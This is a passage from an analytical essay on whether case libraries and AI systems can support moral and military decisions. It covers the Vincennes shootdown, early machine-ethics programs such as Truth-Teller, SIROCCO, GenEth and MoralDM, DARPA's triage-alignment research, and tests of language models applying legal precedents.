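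Rogers did recall a different precedent. On 18 April 1988, during a battle between American and Iranian ships, Iranian fighters took off from the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and an American ship fired at one that ignored its warnings and kept coming. On 3 July the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian flights also used, flew towards the ship and did not answer. A search for the most similar past case would have found the April one, since nearly every feature matched. But the decisive feature was different, because the aircraft on 3 July was an airliner.

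The crew got that feature wrong in several steps. An operator picked up a military identification code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the flight. Someone then labelled the flight an F-14 on the main display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. In the last minute, several men believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing steadily. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously bends the evidence to fit what he already expects.

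The formal models take the factors in a new case as given, but on the *Vincennes* the crew's expectations shaped their reports of which factors were present. A remembered case can be one source of such expectations, although this crew was also in the middle of a battle, had received intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend, and knew that fighters had recently been moved to Bandar Abbas.

Some features also came to support the opposite conclusion, as Dancy would expect. Flying in a civil air corridor is normally a sign that an aircraft is an airliner. Crowe argued that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if it confused his target, and might use a civilian code for the same reason. Both points are reasonable, but a commander who accepts them has few ways left to recognise an innocent aircraft. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre line of the corridor, so he gave some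 weight to the flight being three or four miles off it, although the corridor was 20 miles wide.

The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and "precedent". The U.S. Department of Defense report does not explain which precedent he meant. His situation was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not fighting off boats. Still, the two captains had much the same recent history to draw on and reached opposite conclusions within minutes of each other.

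That history was also lopsided. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A library compiled from those incidents would have made an approaching aircraft look almost certainly military. Yet a single control centre in the region handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, and hardly any of them would have produced an entry, because they passed without incident.

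A captain in the Gulf today could study both the disaster in which a ship held its fire and 37 people died and the one in which a ship fired and 290 died. When an aircraft approaches, which case he should think of depends on whether it is a warplane, which he does not know. Fogarty's recommendations dealt mostly with this problem. He wanted altitude shown on the ship's large screens, better information about civilian flights, and a common method of identifying aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling warplanes from airliners, and suggested live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners.

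## What have case-based ethics programs managed to do?

Between 1995 and 2024, researchers wrote programs that compared dilemmas about honesty, engineering, medicine and killing, though none of these programs selects targets. Most rely on case-based reasoning, in which a computer solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting stored solutions to similar ones. Usually a person first described the situation in terms the program could use, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had to work out for themselves what they were looking at before any past case could help them.

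### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Kevin Ashley, who helped build HYPO and CATO for trade-secret law, also worked with Bruce McLaren on an ethics program. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes how the program compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction she needs. In the other, Terry, a children's baseball coach, discovers in mid-season that his star player is three months too old for the league.

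A stored case in Truth-Teller is a network of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The researchers encoded the cases by hand and gave the program a list of about 80 kinds of relationship and a hierarchy of reasons grouped under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The user supplies both of the cases that the program compares, so it does not search for a relevant one.

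Truth-Teller first matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so the program pairs these as reasons of fairness. Terry's wish to set the children an example has no counterpart in Victor's case. The program then adjusts the strength of each reason. A client depends on her lawyer more than one team depends on another's coach, so fairness counts for more in Victor's case. Finally, the program selects the points worth making and writes them in English. Its text on Victor and Terry gives arguments that each man has the stronger reason to be honest, but doesn't decide between them.

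The program treats one reason as stronger than another if more serious consequences depend on it, or if it is stronger in at least one respect and weaker in none. This rule is cautious in the same way as the formal models of precedent, which also avoid trading one consideration off against another. When the researchers paired Victor's dilemma with that of a man whom a murderer has asked for the address of the next victim, the program classed the two as hard to compare because only one put a life at risk.

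Five ethicists graded twenty of the program's comparisons as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. One of them was Carson Strong, whose version of casuistry McLaren and Ashley hoped eventually to automate. The program averaged 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people, which the researchers mixed in without labels, averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures, but we can conclude little from this about how the program compares with people, because there were only two human texts, on different pairs of cases.

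The graders' complaints are more informative than their marks. Several wanted the program to ask "what if" questions, which it could not do because it treated the facts as fixed. The graders also distrusted its more abstract matches. One objected when it linked a wish for professional status with a wish for money on the grounds that both "produce benefit". Goodman would have expected this problem, since nearly any two actions are alike if the category is broad enough.

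McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used real decisions by the ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers. The board publishes opinions on engineers' conduct, each giving the facts, the relevant provisions of the society's code, any earlier opinions the board relied on, and a verdict. McLaren built a library of about two hundred of these cases. People rewrote the facts of each one in a restricted language, as a chronological list of simple events, and recorded which facts the board had connected with which provision. A provision such as the duty to put public safety first is too abstract for a program to apply directly, so SIROCCO uses these recorded connections to identify the kinds of event to which the board has applied it before.

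In McLaren's worked example, tenants sue the owner of their building over defects that make it unpleasant to live in. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer, who finds structural faults that could endanger the tenants' lives. The lawyer tells him to keep quiet because the information is part of a lawsuit, and he does. SIROCCO first picks out stored cases that share many kinds of event with the new one, then checks whether the events are related and ordered in similar ways. It lists provisions and past cases that may be relevant, and may suggest that one provision overrides another, as safety overrides loyalty to a client. It does not report whether the engineer acted wrongly. When McLaren compared the program's lists with the provisions and cases the board had cited, it did better than ordinary text search.

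McLaren had two kinds of reason for withholding a verdict. In his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), he points out that people can't apply ethical principles by formal deduction, philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and any theory needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer can use it. He also believed that people are obliged to reach the conclusion themselves, and that a program would oversimplify this obligation even if its answers were good. Technical progress could weaken the first kind of reason but would not affect the second.

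Despite McLaren's restraint, the program still influences the decision. An officer who received five cases about imminent threats and none about doubtful identification would probably think about threats. But he could reject the list, and he would know that the judgment was his. McLaren later planned a tutoring program for ethics students based on this work, which suits a tool that supplies material for an argument. A language model can now read the board's opinions as written, so the restricted language that SIROCCO needed is largely obsolete.

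### GenEth and Guarini's network

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine to give verdicts, and thought it could do so safely if it learned only from cases on which ethicists agree. Their early program MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse treatment, such as a man who turns down an antibiotic he badly needs because of an irrational fear of medicine. The health worker must either accept his refusal or try again to persuade him.

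Each case stored in MedEthEx included scores from −2 to +2 for each option on three duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good) and a record of which option the ethicists thought right. The program subtracted one option's scores from the other's, then searched for a condition that fitted every right answer and excluded every wrong one. From four cases it derived the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The scoring allowed only 14 other cases, and ethicists agreed with the rule's answers in all of them.

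GenEth, which the Andersons presented in 2014, applies the same method to any subject. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program revises its principle to fit them. If two cases have identical scores but opposite right answers, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or use a finer scale. The Andersons derived principles for medical treatment, medication reminders, rescue and assisted driving, then gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about these subjects. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent.

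After training, GenEth applies the principle to new situations without retrieving past cases, although it can cite the cases that support the principle. This is close to what the sceptics about legal analogy recommend, which is to keep the principle and discard the cases. GenEth has an advantage over Truth-Teller because anyone can inspect the principle and see what it will permit. But much of the judgment is hidden in the scores. To enter the case of the house near the market, somebody would have to score how badly a strike violates the duty to spare the families and how well it serves the duty to stop the rockets. Whoever chose those numbers would already have made most of the judgment about proportionality.

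The Andersons later extended the work to an eldercare robot, which used a principle of this kind to choose among tasks such as reminding a patient to take medicine and recharging its own battery. They still relied on agreement among ethicists, which is a sensible limit in a care home but would exclude many of the strikes where an officer most needs advice.

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini asked whether a machine could learn to classify moral cases without any stated principle, as Dancy's view of reasons suggests people might. He trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts numerical connections until its outputs fit the examples it is given. Each example was about a sentence long, such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" or a case in which someone lets another person die to make money. The input specified who acted, whether that person killed someone or let someone die,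 the motive and the consequences. The network classified each case as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and Guarini supplied the labels for training.

The network classified most new cases of the same kind the way Guarini would have. He was more doubtful that it could revise its classifications as people do. A person who suspects a mistake can test the verdict against a similar case, as Marius's mother did, though Guarini thought people would find this hard without principles. His network could revise its classifications only by training again on new labels.

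The program dealt with killing, but its few coded features held far less information than an officer has about a house he may bomb. Researchers who still wanted programs to learn verdicts from labelled examples later turned to language models. One of these was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI trained in 2021 on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments.

### MoralDM and the refugee camps

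MoralDM retrieves stored cases and uses them to reach a decision. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues built it to reproduce people's responses in psychology experiments, and they describe it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). In one of their examples, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original experiment would not divert it.

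MoralDM's developers rewrote moral dilemmas in simplified English, and another program turned the sentences into logical statements with some human help. MoralDM then checks the statements for "sacred values", things a community refuses to trade, using a list the developers supplied. In a dilemma about whether to divert a convoy, it scores diverting at +900 and doing nothing at −900. Because causing a death violates a sacred value, MoralDM raises a tolerance setting until it treats the two scores as close, and its rules then favour doing nothing.

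Alongside these rules, the program compares the new dilemma with every solved one in its library. It tries to match the structure of the two stories, giving more weight to what causes what than to surface details. The convoy, for example, matches a road-safety fund that could save 200 lives in a new area, with 50 lives lost in the old one. A stored case counts if the match is close enough and the two dilemmas have the same relation between their outcomes. The program then takes the choice that most of the matching cases support, unless it conflicts with the rules, which take priority.

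On eight dilemmas from two psychology studies, MoralDM always gave the answer that most people had given. In a second experiment, the researchers tested it on all twelve dilemmas from one of those studies, some of which were also in the first set, and it gave the expected answer in eleven. Comparison with stored cases alone also gave the expected answer in eleven, while the rules alone gave it in eight. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because the program had no information that Israelis might regard land as sacred. Comparison produced the expected answer from a stored case about a nature reserve, which is a small but real success for case-based reasoning. However, the language program could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those themselves.

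They also tested what happens as the library grows. They made 254 different libraries of one to seven cases from eight solved dilemmas, and had the comparison method answer the dilemmas each library left out. With more cases, it gave more correct answers and left fewer dilemmas unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, an increase small enough that the researchers could not rule out chance.

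"Correct" here means what most of the experimental subjects chose. A utilitarian would think the subjects had let 900 more people die than necessary, and MoralDM reproduces their choice whether or not it was right. In the first experiment, the researchers added only MoralDM's correct decisions to its library, which kept it from learning from its own errors. An army that let a program store its own past decisions would have no set of correct answers to check them against.

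In 2015 Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus extended MoralDM so that it could select cases to compare without checking every one and merge similar cases into a general pattern. Reasoning from general patterns is closer to what Klein found in fire commanders, who seldom recalled a particular fire.

### A program that imitates trusted medics

The closest military system dealt with treating wounded soldiers, not selecting people to kill. DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up a program called In the Moment to study decisions on which experts disagree. It planned to start with triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when medics can't treat everyone at once. The first cases would involve small units far from a hospital, and later ones would involve mass casualties (DARPA, 2023).

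The program's aims also differed from a casuist's. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, explains that DARPA wanted algorithms that share trusted people's characteristics, such as their tolerance of risk or respect for rules. It defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Contractors therefore measured medics' traits, built systems to imitate those traits, and tested whether other medics would delegate decisions to the systems.

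One of those systems was a case-based decision-maker from Parallax Advanced Research, Knexus Research, a US Navy medical research unit and Drexel University. Drexel's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* compares its method to citing legal precedent. It quotes Christopher Rauch, one of the researchers, who calls the team's form of case-based reasoning the "cornerstone" of the decision-making process. That reasoning relies partly on the past decisions of trusted humans. The team also hoped people would delegate more readily to a system that could point to the earlier decisions behind its choice.

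In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which each stored case consists of a situation, a decision someone made in it, an analysis of that decision, and a score for the trait it expresses. The analysis comes from several tools. According to Rauch, Addison and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, one simulates many possible futures, another estimates facts nobody has observed, and others apply quick rules of thumb like those people use under pressure. In a later chapter, Rauch and colleagues acknowledge that the triage data came from two of the contractors that studied human decision-makers. Before the system makes any decisions, it learns from the stored cases how much weight to give each feature in a comparison.

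For a new situation, the system lists the possible decisions and finds the most similar stored cases for each. It averages the trait scores of those cases to estimate the traits of someone who would make that decision. It then selects the decision whose estimated traits are closest to those of the person it has to imitate.

Suppose that person scores 0.8 on a scale of how strongly they prefer to save as many lives as possible. The system can treat one badly wounded soldier or three soldiers with moderate wounds. The stored decisions nearest to the first option have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. Those nearest to the second have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.7. If all the cases count equally, the system treats the three soldiers, because 0.7 is closer to 0.8 than 0.2 is. If it were imitating someone with a score of 0.1, it would use the same cases but treat the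 one badly wounded soldier.

The library's entries therefore record what a certain kind of person would do, not what was right, so they are not judged cases. This matters for some of the traits the program later studied. "Affiliation focus" is a tendency to favour patients from one's own unit, and "merit focus" is a tendency to favour patients who were not to blame for what happened. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that faithfully imitates a medic who treats his own unit first will also break that rule.

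Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025) later addressed part of this problem in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*. They propose checking a system's decisions against professional rules, in their example the military's guidelines for treating casualties under fire. Their framework also allows departures from the rules if similar departures in past cases were justified. This is much closer to casuistry, and to the way judges distinguish a precedent. Unlike the earlier system, it requires people to decide which past departures were justified.

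### How well the imitation worked

In simulated triage in 2024, the case-based system matched its target decision-makers better when it took their traits into account. Mainali and colleagues then rebuilt it to choose health insurance and compared it with two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They trained it on 5,000 questions and tested all three systems on 1,000 others, each asked on behalf of three imaginary people with low, moderate and high tolerance of risk. The case-based system and GPT-4 both chose the expected plan 89.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 89.5 per cent of the time.

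The case-based system imitated the moderate person better than the language models did. The researchers suggest that moderation is hard to describe in a prompt without borrowing words from the extremes, whereas the case-based system only needs the number 0.5. This is an advantage of storing cases with scores. However, another neural network had determined the level of risk each plan expressed, so these results show agreement with a formula about people rather than with anyone's actual choices.

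Soldiers and medics took part in the tests of trust. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, report three studies that used triage scenarios. In the first, ten people, some without medical training, answered 28 questions. Their answers fell into clusters, which suggested that people have distinct styles of triage. A single score left out too much, so the researchers then represented each person's answers as a curve showing how often and how strongly that person leaned each way. They measured alignment by how closely a system's curve matched the person's.

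In the next study, 32 medics, nurses, doctors and paramedics judged decision-makers without knowing whether they were human. Alignment did not significantly predict trust. The researchers thought they had asked too few questions, about twelve for each trait when they needed 30 to 50 per person. They also thought the scenarios had left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. They then added a standard injury score for each patient and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected.

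With these changes, alignment predicted trust and delegation for one trait, the preference for saving the most lives, but the results remained weak for the other, concern with patients' later quality of life. The researchers then devised a new measure of the traits and reanalysed the same data, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for both. Because they chose this measure after a disappointing result, the quality-of-life finding deserves less confidence than if they had chosen it in advance, and it needs a new test. Cohn and colleagues used both the case-based system and a language model and do not report separate results, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

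A larger test favoured alignment more clearly. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. When participants had to choose between a system aligned with them and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. They also gave higher trust ratings to decision-makers more like themselves, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The systems appear to have been language models, so the result supports imitating traits more than using a case library.

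None of these studies shows that the delegated decisions were better. People may prefer a machine that makes the same mistakes they do. For example, a medic who favours his own unit might trust a system because it favours that unit too.

In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA used the method at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the procedure. The researchers first measured participants' priorities in simulated mass-casualty events, on a computer and then in virtual reality. These priorities included merit focus, affiliation focus, and concern for the quality and the number of lives saved. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched a participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and chose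 whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was a machine. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gave no results, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still going on.

By then In the Moment's researchers had also developed systems that needed no library of past decisions. Hu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six traits and prompted a language model to express a chosen trait. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, in *ALIGN* (2025), built a later version that lets users compare differently aligned models side by side. In one scenario, the unaligned model treats a thief first because he has the most serious injuries, and users can see whether a model with other priorities would treat him later.

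### What people supplied and what the programs did

People made many of the important judgments in each program before it ran.

| Program | What people supplied | What the program did without them |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Both dilemmas, the reasons in each, and the principles behind them | Matched and ranked the reasons, and wrote the comparison |
| SIROCCO | The board's opinions, the encoded facts, and the links from facts to provisions | Found similar cases and relevant provisions |
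| GenEth | The duties, the scores and the right answers | Found a principle that fitted them and applied it |
| Guarini's network | The features and the labels | Learned how the features combine, and classified new cases |
| MoralDM | The sacred values, the simplified stories and the answer key | Compared the stories and chose an option |
| In the Moment's case-based system | The traits, the scored decisions and the person to imitate | Predicted outcomes, weighted the features and chose an option |

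The programs still did some of what Goodman's argument seems to reserve for people. Guarini's network and the triage system both learned from examples how much each feature should count, so nobody had to state in advance which resemblances mattered most. But people had to list the features and supply the answers or scores that the systems learned from. GenEth goes slightly further, because a contradiction between two cases alerts the ethicist that the list of features is incomplete, though the ethicist still has to work out what is missing. None of these programs would have taken the white flag on the roof into account unless somebody had encoded it.

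Cohn and colleagues think their methods could also apply to rules of engagement. An army could then measure how much risk to civilians its trusted commanders accept, and have a system imitate one of them. A system built on a human rights lawyer's past decisions might wait for a better look at a house, while one built on a combat commander's might bomb it, even if both were excellent imitations. The army would settle much of the question in advance by choosing whom to imitate.

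## Can language models choose and apply the right precedent?

Earlier ethics programs could compare cases only after people had labeled or scored them. A language model, which learns from a vast body of text, can read a case in ordinary words. The officer could give it the intelligence file on the house near the market, add a few hundred reports of past strikes with their verdicts, and ask which apply. If a report mentioned a man waving something white, the model could take that into account even if no programmer had listed it as a factor.

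The possibility that language models can choose and apply the right precedent is the strongest present reason to think a case library could work without practitioners. Aristotle thought collections of laws and medical treatments were of little use to inexperienced people, who cannot choose well among them. If a model can choose well, it could do so for a lieutenant who has never decided a case. It would have to separate the past cases that matter from those that only look similar, notice when a difference should change the verdict, and apply the precedents that remain. So far, researchers have tested models much more thoroughly on following a given precedent than on picking the right one.

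### Training a model on verdicts

One way to use a large set of judged cases is to train a model on all of them and then have it judge new cases without consulting the set. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe in *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025). They trained Delphi to predict the judgments of American participants, and it handled new situations better than the off-the-shelf language models they compared it with. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also reproduced social biases and handled the norms of other cultures poorly.

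In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that predicting popular verdicts is different from moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes. They also cite experiments from 2022 in which language models did better than people on sets of ethics questions, but gave the opposite verdict when somebody reworded a question without changing its moral content. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction between prediction and reasoning still applies to Delphi's method.

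An army officer can't find out which past verdict lies behind Delphi's answer, so he can't argue that his own case is different. A general who wanted to overrule one bad verdict would have to change the training data and retrain the model.

### Building a repository of cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington proposed keeping the cases outside the model, where people can read and change them. They worked out the process for a chatbot that people ask for legal advice.

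The researchers began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum about legal problems. In one, someone running a mobile game company that collects and sells the data of its millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The researchers then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. They showed the experts five kinds of reply, ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer citing particular laws, and asked which were appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, it depended on factors such as where it operates and whether any users are children.

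GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases along the dimensions the experts had named. For the game company's case, it produced versions in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data only for themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be, and correct any new versions that make no sense.

The rewriting step automates what Jonsen's casuist does when he lines up cases and asks what changed from one to the next. For the house, a model could change the age of the sighting from an hour to a day to four days and keep everything else fixed. Experienced officers could then mark where they would stop approving the strike. Real operations would never supply a series of cases in which only one feature varied.

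But the model varies only the details that the experts mention, so a white flag would appear in the series only if somebody in a workshop had thought of it. The officers would also be judging strikes that never happened, so they could not find out afterwards who had been in the house.

### Retrieving, selecting and deciding

Two members of the team then tested a way of deciding new cases from stored ones, described in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025). A program turns the text of each case into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then retrieves the 15 past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common verdict among the precedents becomes the decision, and the closest precedent breaks a tie. For example, if a model marked five past strikes as precedents,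 and commanders had forbidden three and allowed two, the method would forbid the new strike.

Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating the toxicity of social media posts as two groups of people would rate them. They recruited 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform, and also gave the tasks to a language model. For comparison, people and the model also did the tasks using written rules, such as a community's published guidelines.

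Cases worked better than rules in four of the five groups. They raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the model. The exception was a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Its moderators tended to leave doubtful comments up, so precedents may have had less to clarify.

After choosing their precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdicts. In the four groups where cases had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules, so people gained from the cases only when the precedents they had chosen were binding. In the forum about quarrels, participants' own verdicts were 20 percentage points more accurate than verdicts based on rules, but binding precedents made no significant difference. The result for the other four groups is a problem for an army that wants a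 library of cases to advise its officers but leave the decision to them.

Accuracy here meant matching the past decisions of the moderators or raters. The experiment therefore shows that cases convey a group's habits better than its written rules do. A model given the verdicts of the casuists who excused killing over a slap might have learned to excuse it too. The experiment used an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had to consider the precedents one at a time because together they exceeded the amount of text it could process at once. Current models can compare them side by side.

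The selection step matters most for a case library, and the experiment leaves it rather vague. The prompt defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Any two comments have some similarities, so the model had to decide which ones count. The prompt also included the old verdict, so a model already likely to remove a comment could have picked cases in which moderators removed one. The precedents would then have added nothing to its initial judgment. A stricter test would hide the verdicts until the model had made its selection.

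Retrieval can fail before selection begins. If the decisive case is not among the 15 retrieved, careful selection cannot recover it. Chen and Zhang found that results became unpredictable when the program retrieved only one or three cases. A search by overall resemblance would also have given the captain of the *Vincennes* the wrong precedent.

### Cases or written principles

The main alternative to a case library is a list of principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write the principles, a model uses them to compare possible answers, and those comparisons guide further training. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) weighs this method against the use of cases. He wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the Washington team.

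Caputo argues that a language model works much like a judge, who finds patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case. The model extends patterns in its training text. Sometimes several extensions fit the past equally well, and something else has to settle the choice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should choose the reading that shows the law in its best moral light, an approach Caputo compares to Constitutional AI. The case repositories follow the approach of Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, who thought judges could reason by analogy from case to case and agree on outcomes without agreeing on a theory, as the National Commission did.

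Caputo favors precedents because a principle leaves too much undefined. A model told to be "just" takes the word's meaning from its training text, and its behavior in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict. A set of just decisions makes the meaning more definite. The argument is particularly strong for proportionality, because lawyers have not agreed on what "excessive" means. A model would learn more from twenty judged strikes, each recorded with its expected deaths and military gain, than from the word alone.

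Caputo also sees that cases run into Goodman's problem, because somebody has to decide which similarities matter. In the workshops, the experts have already made that decision. He would instead let a model generate many varied applications of a principle and ask the public to judge them. He expects the important similarities to emerge from the pattern of answers. He also wants people to be able to correct how a model extends its precedents, as a legislature can pass a law to overturn a court's decision.

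Removing the experts, however, would leave the model to choose which variations to generate. Public judgment also works less well where the facts are technical. Most people can judge whether a chatbot's reply about a lease is helpful, but few know what a particular bomb will do to the building next door. Caputo's suggestion that developers combine principles with cases is easier to accept. A written ban on attacking people who surrender would protect the man with the white flag even if the library contained no case like his.

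Caputo's comparison of language models with judges is weakest on authority. A precedent binds a judge because a court with authority over the case decided it. A model's training text contains the excuses of war criminals as well as the judgments of the tribunals that convicted them. Caputo acknowledges part of this problem. Dworkin's judge discards any reading of past cases that expresses no principle of justice, whereas developers train models on almost any text they can get.

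### Following a precedent that somebody else has chosen

The clearest evidence that models can apply a precedent comes from experiments first designed for human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, had supplied Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The deciding issue was whether a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if the help was "specifically directed" towards it.

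The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent either required specific direction, which favoured acquittal, or did not. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, a difference with no legal relevance. In an earlier study, 31 American federal judges who decided the appeal tended to discount the precedent and favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done. Other models mostly did the same.

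Models newer than GPT-4o do even better. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a different experiment with GPT-5. A passenger was badly hurt in a car driven by her friend, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas would cap part of her damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would let her recover the full $750,000. In some versions the judge had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which under the supplied authorities was the state where both people lived.

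GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose it 52 per cent of the time. Only some older models, which do not work through a problem before answering, did slightly worse than the judges. Posner and Saran point out that judges who departed from the expected answer were not necessarily careless. A judge may use the discretion that a phrase like "most significant relationship" gives him, or may depart from the formal law because he thinks justice requires it.

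On these results, a current model would follow a clear and relevant precedent more faithfully than many experienced judges. That would be valuable to an army worried about officers who sympathise with one family and not another, but the model would also follow a bad precedent faithfully.

In both experiments, though, the researchers had already chosen the authorities. In the war-crimes appeal, the two precedents were real decisions by the same appeals chamber, from 2004 and 2014, that disagreed on whether the law required specific direction. The chamber acquitted Perišić in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, then held the following year that the law did not require it. The choice of which decision to put in the file largely determined the result. An army's library would contain both decisions, and the model would have to work out which one governed.

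There is less evidence on finding precedents. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 finding by Mentzingen and colleagues that language models can retrieve relevant precedents from a database, even when given only a shortened version of the new case. They also cite a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers when asked exactly the same legal question more than once, some of them on as many as half the questions. GPT-5's perfect record suggests that newer models are much more consistent when the law is clear, but it does not show how consistent they are when two precedents support opposite outcomes.

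### Telling an important difference from a trivial one

A model that finds a similar case still has to judge whether the differences matter. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested this with the factors from CATO, the program that taught law students to distinguish cases. They gave models pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors listed for each, so the models did not have to find the factors in a story. They also supplied a chart showing which broader legal concerns each factor supports, and how strongly.

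The easiest task was to list the differences that could weaken the precedent. In the next, the model had to say whether a particular difference could be played up or down. Suppose drone video identified the target of a past strike, but nobody has such video of the man in the house. An officer could play down this difference if an intercepted phone call identified the man just as well. He could not if a reliable report placed the man in another town and the officer had only a neighbour's tip. The hardest task was to find every difference that could be played up but not down.

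All the models listed the differences perfectly. On the second task, accuracy ranged from 65 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 per cent for GPT-5. On the third, the models that reason before answering scored only 11 to 34 per cent, with a version of Qwen3 scoring highest. Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to write more reasoning before a wrong answer than before a right one. On the second task, GPT-5 wrote about 45 per cent more text when it was wrong.

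The models were from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The scoring was also strict, since a model that found three of four important differences got no credit. And the task was closer to a logic puzzle than to a moral judgment. The researchers' program computed the right answers by applying fixed rules to the chart, and an army could use such a program alongside a language model. The hard part would be drawing the chart, because somebody has to decide whether a phone call identifies a man as well as a video does.

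### Picking out what matters

In most of these tests, people had done much of the work before the model started. *Beyond Verdicts*, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at AAAI, a leading artificial intelligence conference, found the same thing in a survey of 69 papers on models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025. Almost all the papers gave models short scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stood out. Only one gave them a raw stream of information and left them to find those features. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

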